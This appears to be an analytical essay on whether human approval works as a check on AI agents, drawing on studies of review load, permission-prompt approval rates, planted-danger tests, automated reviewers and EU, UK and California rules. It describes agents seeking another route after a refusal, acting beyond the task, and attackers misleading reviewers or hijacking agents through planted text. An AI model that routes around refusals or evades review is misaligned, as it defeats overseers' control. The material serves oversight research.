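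Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make the thresholds visible, so these figures are not predictions for an actual accounts department. The jump would probably be less sharp in a real office. When they add a small cost that grows with the square of the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual, but the conflict between worker and firm remains.

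Some omissions matter more for business software. The model covers one worker and one task, and her checking ability never changes, so she can't improve with practice or lose skills she no longer uses. All failures count as equally bad, whereas a payment to a fraudster is much worse than a missed discount. The worker also never mistakes a correct result for an error, so when Huang and colleagues fitted the model to records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays, they set aside cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI answer. The clinician got 44.7% of the X-rays entirely right alone, the AI 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help 39.5%. With those figures, working by hand is the better choice under the model. A hospital or company could use its own records to estimate the model's quantities in the same way, but the exercise doesn't test whether people behave as the model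 predicts.

### Moving the work to another firm

A company whose staff can't check an agent's work might hope to buy the whole service from a vendor that answers for the result. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain why this works for some tasks and not others. They distinguish the interface boundary, where users start a task and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. Agents make the interface boundary easier to move because they can find and combine other companies' services, but the accountability boundary may stay where it is.

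Whether control of a task moves to another organisation depends on how much work it takes to check the output and whether responsibility can pass to that organisation, by contract, under professional rules or in practice. If checking is easy and responsibility can pass, a company can buy the task as a component. Reading the supplier's name and the amount from an invoice probably meets both conditions, since a clerk can compare the result with the document in seconds and a vendor could agree to correct its mistakes at its own expense. If checking is hard or responsibility can't pass, the organisation that answers for the work keeps control of it. Hydari and Muzaffar give an auditor's sign-off as an example.

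Many jobs contain both kinds of task, and for these they describe a dual-track strategy. In a payment run, for example, an outside agent could read the invoices and match them to orders, while the company keeps the decision to release the money and the evidence for that decision. The agent could still submit a batch and check its status through a programming interface, but that connection doesn't determine which firm has to defend the payment afterwards.

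Splitting up the work can also create what Hydari and Muzaffar call "rule debt". Suppose the clerk adds "always pay the electricity company first" to her agent's standing instructions, and a colleague tells another agent to pay the oldest bill first. Both instructions now work as company policy, but neither has an official owner, a history of changes or a record of testing. Such rules used to be in the ledger's settings. Somebody will eventually have to find and reconcile the new ones, and a calculation of the hours the agents saved is unlikely to include that work. Hydari and Muzaffar's argument is theoretical, with illustrations but no measurements of how much rule debt companies have built up.

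### Is checking the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the problem of checking to the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls with cheaper computing and accumulated knowledge, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on people's time and experience. As the gap between them widens, agents can do more work that nobody can afford to check. People's capacity to verify then limits the economy, and extra output adds real value only to the extent that someone can establish that it is what people wanted.

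They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Judging how long a supplier will wait to be paid may belong there, since months can pass before anyone learns whether the agent judged well.

In Huang and colleagues' model, the firm suffers when its workers don't check the agents' work. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm may gain from deploying unchecked agents, because part of the damage falls on others. The firm's interests then conflict with those of everyone it deals with, much as its workers' interests conflict with its own. If an agent pays the wrong suppliers, for instance, suppliers' staff spend hours chasing the money, and the company that saved on checking doesn't pay for those hours.

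They also expect good checkers to become scarcer. People learn to recognise a suspicious invoice by processing hundreds of ordinary ones, and agents are taking over that work. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a California town hall in July 2026, Wu (2026) cites a 16% relative fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the argument but doesn't measure anyone's ability to check. They consider using AI to check AI a poor substitute for human checkers, because the systems may share blind spots and give a false sense of safety.

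Programming is the best test of these claims so far because agents have been writing code longer than they have been paying invoices. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Coding activity, measured in saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous ones. The 180% rise in activity yielded smaller gains closer to a finished product, with 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

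Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. With an elasticity that low, more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other, so a large increase in AI's contribution alone can have a modest effect on final output. For illustration, suppose a standard production formula has this elasticity and puts equal weights on the two inputs. Multiplying AI's contribution by 2.8 while human effort stays the same then raises output by only 24%, and even an unlimited AI contribution would raise it by only 26%.

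These results support the idea that human work limits output, but they don't show that checking is the limiting step. People also have to decide what to build, make it work with other software and prepare it for release. The 180% figure may overstate the extra work if agents save changes in smaller pieces. Part of the limit is customer demand, and better checking won't create demand for an app that nobody wants. New apps became more common, but MIT Sloan reports no corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews.

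*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined checking directly, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in accepted pull requests. By the end of the study, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI accounted for only part of that increase. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated the gain from adopting and using the tools at about 46%, though they caution that developers chose when to start and how much to use them.

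The company's total volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

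The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Human checking at the company failed to keep pace with output, which looks broadly consistent with the first part of Catalini and colleagues' argument.

Output kept growing despite the shortage of human checking, and the predicted damage hasn't appeared in the available measures. The share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after merging. Automated review may have replaced the missing human review well enough, or it may be too early to tell. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so many of them had been in use for only a few months when the study ended. Somebody also has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. Hidden faults could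 therefore build up for quite a while as both rates stayed flat.

The company was also an unusually favourable place for the experiment. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and the gains were much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022. In Chen and Stratton's broader study, reviews became more thorough after firms adopted agents, judging by their length and comments, so thinner review isn't inevitable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the median gap between these and pull requests with such signs was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators,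 the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

An accounts department has less room to experiment like this because payments are harder to undo than code. Also, He and colleagues can't tell how many of the silent approvals followed a careful reading. When the finance manager releases a batch of payments, the record doesn't show whether the manager read it carefully either.

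## Does human approval work as a check?

A finance manager can approve a batch of payments without verifying it. To verify the contractor's €9,000, she needs a few minutes, a view of the old and new bank details side by side, and enough experience to know that a change of account sent by email should be confirmed by phone. She also needs the power to refuse and a reason to use it. She will probably release the batch if holding it up brings complaints from the warehouse and nobody traces a bad payment back to her.

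Approval screens for agents often leave out information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and people's files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves anything hidden inside the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that sometimes the action itself doesn't contain what the approver needs to know. For example, a manager who sees only a payment can't tell that the agent changed the supplier's bank details an hour earlier.

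Refusing a request can also have less effect than it seems to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal. That helps if the manager objected only to the method, but if she objected to paying the contractor at all, the same payment may appear in the next batch.

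### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts when Anthropic first published a figure, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are careless. Suppose 3 prompts in every 100 are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses exactly those three approves 97%, but so does someone who refuses three at random, and that person misses every dangerous prompt about nine times out of ten.

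An automated reviewer has an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that approves or rejects riskier requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of them.

Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for requests to approve a single action. So users are willing to say no. But plans are partly a matter of taste, so rejecting one doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, in which case a product that learns from past approvals will wrongly treat them as evidence of trust.

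To find out whether approvers are checking, somebody has to plant a request that they ought to refuse.

### Planted dangers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

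The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have felt that mistakes wouldn't matter. Anthropic was also about to make automated review the default, and the result supports that decision. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout a session. But the people who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked faster.

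People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one group, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied every action an agent proposed during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants blocked about 60% of these seven, and spent roughly eight seconds on each action they reviewed.

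The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Anthropic's testers, but Yan's participants had some clear advantages. They faced only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient. Not every approval was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but they may well have appreciated.

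### Calling the agent an employee

Experienced managers checking documents in their own field also miss a lot. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 personnel and finance managers, 813 of whom completed an experiment and passed its attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Personnel managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers varied only the supposed author, which was an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 that reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex.

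Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts caught about 41% of the errors. In the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee did not significantly change this share or any other main outcome.

The label did matter to one group, managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts (23% of those surveyed). The table shows this group's averages under the "tool" label, and the same averages with the estimated effect of the "employee" label added.

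| Managers at firms with agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer, at a possible cost | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The drop in the first row is the 16% that most accounts of the research quote. The accuracy score also penalises false alarms, so the 16% isn't the fall in errors caught, which was slightly larger. Calling the author a human employee produced no comparable drop. These figures come from a March 2026 draft. A July version is subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same 23% and 16% from it.

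Wiles explains the result with the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think that Steve made it. On this view, the label gives the manager less reason to care. This explanation fits the shift in responsibility and would also explain why the label had no effect at firms where an "AI employee" is only a phrase.

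Asking for another reviewer was usually the right decision in the experiment, which paid managers for asking when they had missed more than half the errors, as most had. With the "employee" label, managers' requests also matched their performance better, although the rise in requests looks like passing the buck and Wiles describes it that way. In a company, the second reviewer costs money and may assume that the first has read the document.

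The effect deserves caution because it appears in only one subgroup and the overall result is null. If 23% of the managers who finished came from firms with agents on the organisation chart, each label had only about 60 of them. The researchers also couldn't assign managers to such firms at random. They found no similar pattern for company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI, but firms that put software on the organisation chart may differ in other ways.

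Press coverage has often left out that the finding applies only to firms that have put AI agents on their org charts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, an article for Fortune, applies the finding about missed errors to everyone who saw the "AI employee" label. So does BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which puts the fall in errors found at 18%, even though BCG's researchers ran the experiment with Wiles. HCAMag opens with the general claim and gives the restriction further down. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, written for MIT, says that the differences in the full sample were insignificant. On this evidence, a company that has never put an agent on its org chart has little reason to expect that a human-sounding name will weaken its reviews.

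### Why people stop looking

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper on industrial plants, "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate an operator's job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand also lose the skill they would need in an emergency.

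Rarity alone makes faults harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. So if an agent improves until only one payment in a hundred is wrong, the finance manager could find the remaining errors harder to catch.

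Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. Attackers can exploit this bias. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to wear approvers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

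In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that even an unbiased, diligent reviewer will stop checking properly when there are too many decisions to approve. A reviewer can understand each decision as long as the number needing approval per hour is no larger than the number a person can properly verify. As the number grows, each decision gets less time, and beyond some multiple of that limit, none gets enough for the reviewer to work out what it does and how it could fail. The reviewer then relies on substitutes, such as a passed automated test. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review because the reviewer still signs off but no longer understands the decision. Their argument covers decisions that are irreversible or where errors are expensive, such as payments.

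Suppose the finance manager has an hour a day for approvals and needs three minutes to verify a payment, so she can verify 20 a day (H = 20). If agents send her 240 payments, she has 15 seconds for each. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, more automated tests won't help and may make things worse, because she will more often read a green tick instead of opening the invoice, which takes longer.

They offer no data, and their claim that people cannot partly preserve verification past the threshold seems too strong. Instead of dividing her hour equally, the manager could verify 20 payments properly and release the other 220 unread. Something like this happened at the software company studied by He and colleagues, where reviewers seem to have rationed their attention. Most of the extra load went into silent approvals, but changes written by AI drew about 9% more human comments than other changes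 and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

Reviewers may not ration their scrutiny well, however. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in the open-source projects it studied closed without any explicit review. Among these changes, work by contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than work by core members, although ideally it would get more.

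### Fewer approvals, better chosen

The obvious remedy is to ask people only about decisions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists several ways to do this, such as having a person approve the plan before the agent starts, or flagging actions nobody can undo. It also describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so the person can change the details. With the second option, the manager could cut a €28,000 payment to the €26,000 the company has left, instead of having to accept or reject the whole amount.

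Reducing the number of approval prompts may not help much on its own. Besides the group that approved every action, Yan tested two designs meant to reduce the burden on users. In one, an AI model allowed the actions it classified as safe and passed the rest to the user. In the other, users set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

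| Who decided | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model first, then the user | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

In the second design, seven of the ten remaining prompts concerned actions outside the task, so the user was mostly being asked about the actions that needed review. Refusals still didn't rise. But going from 18 prompts to 10 is a small change, and it is weak evidence about someone who faces hundreds.

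The rules did worst, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when prompted. Selection could explain part of the difference, since the strictest users had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. It can't explain much of the difference for spending, where 31 of 35 people chose "ask" and 61% of them then bought the lounge pass, compared with 32% of those asked to approve every action. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already been careful. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for the rules group, so not all of its members were randomly assigned.

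Making approval prompts more informative seems more promising than showing fewer of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could undo the action. For the contractor's payment, the prompt could read "new bank account, first payment, cannot be recalled". No experiment has yet tested whether such a line makes a finance manager check the payment more carefully.

### Sampling, limits and undoing

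A manager who can't verify every payment can verify a random sample, as auditors do. If one of the day's 240 payments is fraudulent and she checks 20, she has a one in twelve chance of seeing it. But if the agent makes the same mistake in 12 of the payments, say by ignoring a discount, she has about a two in three chance of finding at least one. Sampling will therefore usually miss a single fraud, but it is a fairly good way to learn that an agent keeps getting something wrong. No one seems to have tested it with agents in business software. The company could also plant a false invoice now and then to learn how much its approvers catch, as airports do with baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans.

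Limits on what the agent can do work even when nobody is checking. If the ledger blocks transfers of more than €2,000 a day to any account added in the past month, the contractor's €9,000 can't go out in one payment, even if the manager has signed off on it. Limits can also replace many approvals. In an illustration Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions needed no approval because they stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can read and edit certain files but can't reach the network.

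People loosen limits that annoy them. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission to run commands, and many of these were broad enough to allow almost anything. An accounts department can at least keep the limits in settings that its clerks can't change.

If an agent's actions can be reversed, a manager can check them afterwards and see the result, not only a description of it. A company can make payments partly reversible, as code is, by scheduling them a day ahead so that anyone can cancel them until the bank's cut-off. Most suppliers would be little affected by the delay, though an electricity company might not accept it. The delay helps only if someone reviews the payments during that day.

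### Letting another AI approve

Automated reviewers have the most evidence behind them, nearly all of it from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 that it had let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

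OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of an agent overstepping. In the illustration above, it reviewed the 720 actions that fell outside the sandbox and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue in 4 of those cases, and only 3 questions reached a person. Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by the company's staff but missed 17% of the real oversteps mentioned earlier.

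Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% with automated review. Users had picked their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who used which mode and for what. A model, not a person, graded the harm. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted text succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with automated review. Without the review, 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

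Neither company treats its reviewer as sufficient. Trębacz and colleagues report that attackers in their tests misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it does not guarantee security. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, objects that an AI reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automated reviewers judge better when someone has spelled out the permitted scope. For the clerk's agent, the company could specify "pay only undisputed invoices, and only to accounts on the confirmed list".

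An automated reviewer can hold the agent to that instruction on the two-hundredth payment as strictly as on the first. A good forgery can still deceive it, so somebody has to phone the contractor. Anthropic likewise recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The finance manager is more likely to review the contractor's payment well if it is one of three questions she gets that day and the screen shows both account numbers.

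## Which decisions must remain human?

If the finance manager can review only a few payments properly each day, somebody has to choose which ones reach her. Four reasons are commonly given for leaving a decision to a person. The law may require it. The company may owe the person affected someone who can hear and answer them. A mistake may do large or permanent harm. Or people may want to keep the decision for themselves.

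None of these grounds automatically requires a person to make the decision. It might be enough for someone to watch the agent and be able to stop it, or to reconsider the result when somebody complains.

### What the law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Article 22 therefore requires a human to make these decisions unless an exception applies. A company that relies on contractual necessity or explicit consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

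A person's approval may not be enough to satisfy the EU's limits on automated decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, that the score itself is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves whatever an agent proposes may not count as the decision-maker.

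The European Commission wants to make automated decisions easier. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so Article 22 applies unchanged for now.

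The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Companies may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". For most decisions, UK law therefore requires human involvement only on appeal. To automate significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, a company generally needs explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest.

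Both versions depend on whether a person was really involved, and companies can misjudge this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Chambers, the ICO found that many employers using automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

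The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems classified as high-risk, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They do not have to make each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police and border control if the law considers it disproportionate.

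The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most, because a clerk who can see a mistake but not stop it would not satisfy the rule. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that buys a hiring agent in 2026 could therefore avoid these duties for some time, though the exemption may not last because vendors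 change their agents so often.

It is also unclear how regulators will tell effective oversight from oversight in name only. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but only an experiment would show whether the person overseeing the system notices when to press it.

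Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. The ban covers decisions a patient would want to contest, so it guards against wrongful refusals rather than wasteful approvals.

| Rule | Applies in December 2026? | What a person has to do |
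|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Make the decision or, under the contract and consent exceptions, reconsider it on request |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes | In most cases, reconsider the decision on request |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| California's rule on medical necessity | Yes | Make the decision, as a licensed professional |

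Very little of this applies to the clerk's invoices. The AI Act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. It does list assessing an individual's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so the manufacturer would face the duties for high-risk uses if it used an agent to decide which self-employed customers could pay later. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so it gives the packaging firm no rights as a business.

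The contractor may be different, because if he is self-employed, an agent that withholds his €9,000 on its own has made an automated decision about a person. Whether the effect is "significant" could depend on his finances, since the same delay might leave one contractor unable to pay his rent and not affect another. In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the UK rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. Inside Privacy reports that, because of this problem, the draft encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who will be seriously affected. The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set. An agent that decides for itself to hold an invoice with new bank details might therefore be covered, even though an old payment program that holds every such invoice probably would not be.

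### Someone who can hear and answer

A person who loses out because of a decision may know something the software didn't consider. The branch managers Lee and colleagues interviewed could listen to such customers but do little about the result. A hearing is useful only if the listener can understand an unexpected reason and has the power to act on it.

An agent could meet part of this need. If the contractor writes at midnight to explain why he changed banks, an agent can read his message at once and look for evidence that supports it. It may well give him more attention than a tired clerk would. But he may also want someone to give him the company's reasons and stand by them. Only a person who can commit the company, and who will have to answer for the reasons if they are bad, can do that.

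This still doesn't show that a person must decide first. American constitutional law offers a useful way to tell when a hearing must come before benefits stop and when it can come after. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone with nothing else to live on can't wait for an appeal. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that officials could stop disability benefits before offering a full hearing. The Court weighed the importance of the interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government.

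These cases bind only public bodies, but their reasoning applies to manufacturers too. A prompt appeal to someone with authority is usually enough if the company can correct a mistake later, but the company has to hear the person before it acts if that person can't bear the wait. The contractor should at least get a phone call before the company holds his money for long. The electricity company mainly needs the name of somebody who can deal with a late bill.

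In a stronger version of the argument, some decisions, such as dismissing an employee, are judgements about a person, and respect requires another person to make them. An employee of twenty years might reasonably feel wronged if nobody at the company had considered her case, even if the agent's decision was careful and correct. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, draws a related distinction between transactional decisions and relational ones, such as which customer needs a phone call instead of another automated email. This is a technology executive's opinion rather than research, but it helps explain why the packaging supplier, who has waited 40 days, might deserve a call from the clerk.

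The legal scholar Aziz Huq disputed the general claim in a 2020 article, "A Right to a Human Decision". He argued that the case for such a right is weaker than it looks, partly because outsiders can't inspect human reasoning either, and that people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. This is persuasive for a credit limit but less so for a dismissal, where the employee may have a complaint that better calibration wouldn't resolve because it isn't about accuracy.

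### When a mistake would do great harm

Singapore's guidance on agents rests mainly on the risk of harm. The IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and Conventus Law places it among Singapore's non-binding instruments. It advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an action, for example:

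- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- actions the user has chosen to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA evidently doesn't mean the second item literally, which would send every payment and every email to the finance manager. It accepts that continuous oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", and it describes four degrees of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. In one of the middle arrangements, the agent asks for approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Under the framework, the company chooses the arrangement and the amount.

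IMDA suggests refusing an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable, which is harder to apply to the invoices. Refusing is sensible for the contractor's payment but not for the electricity bill, where the harm would come from not paying and a checkpoint on payments wouldn't prevent it.

High stakes also don't favour a person in themselves. Suppose the agent gets a decision wrong with probability *a*, a person gets it wrong with probability *h*, a mistake costs *L*, and the person's time costs *c*. Leaving the decision to the person reduces the expected loss only if

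(*a* − *h*) × *L* > *c*

The higher the stakes, the stronger the case for letting whoever makes fewer mistakes decide. Suppose the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and the person in 1%, and each decision takes €15 worth of the person's time. On a €9,000 payment, the person reduces the expected loss by €90, well above the €15 cost. On a €200 payment, the reduction is only €2, so the agent should decide. If the error rates were swapped, the person would add €90 to the expected loss on the €9,000 payment and €900 on a €90,000 payment.

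A person who checks the agent's proposal might make a better decision than the person or the agent would alone, but the evidence on human approval shows that such checks often fail.

The formula leaves out two reasons for caution. First, it treats mistakes as separate events, but an agent can quickly repeat the same mistake across hundreds of payments. Second, it assumes the company knows the error rates. The company may have years of experience with its clerks but only a few months with the agent, and an agent's average performance on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how it handles a forged email. If an action is irreversible, the company can't correct the agent's mistakes later, so uncertainty about *a* is a reason to keep a person involved until there is better evidence.

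### What people want to keep

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States about delegating 45 tasks to an AI agent. The tasks came from nine areas of life, including work, travel, health and personal finance. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

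| Answer | All areas | Work | Personal finance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entire amount | 15.0% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| None | 16.0% | – | 18.7% | 31.8% |

The other answers fell in between, and 25.8% of all answers were "a lot". On average, people trusted a human worker and a human working with an agent about equally, and trusted an agent alone less.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work while a person keeps oversight or the final say. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But the written answers only modestly support this conclusion. Of the 2,156 that the researchers could classify, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task and 66.2% asked it to help or work alongside the person (some did both). Only 8.8% explicitly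 kept a power to review, approve, choose or override.

That figure could be too low. The researchers asked how people wanted the AI to perform the task, and someone who takes a final "OK" button for granted might not mention it. The researchers also asked only people who had accepted at least some automation. The survey therefore shows that many people want to stay involved, but not how many would insist on final approval.

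Once the researchers took other factors into account, people who thought a task affected the well-being of those they cared about were also no less willing to automate it. Trust in the agent mattered much more. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more automation. Asking people what they want to automate is therefore a poor substitute for asking what harm a task could do, or what the people affected are owed. The participants were imagining their own tasks, so their answers don't show what a supplier or a job applicant would want.

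*Future of Work with AI Agents*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent, and on nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

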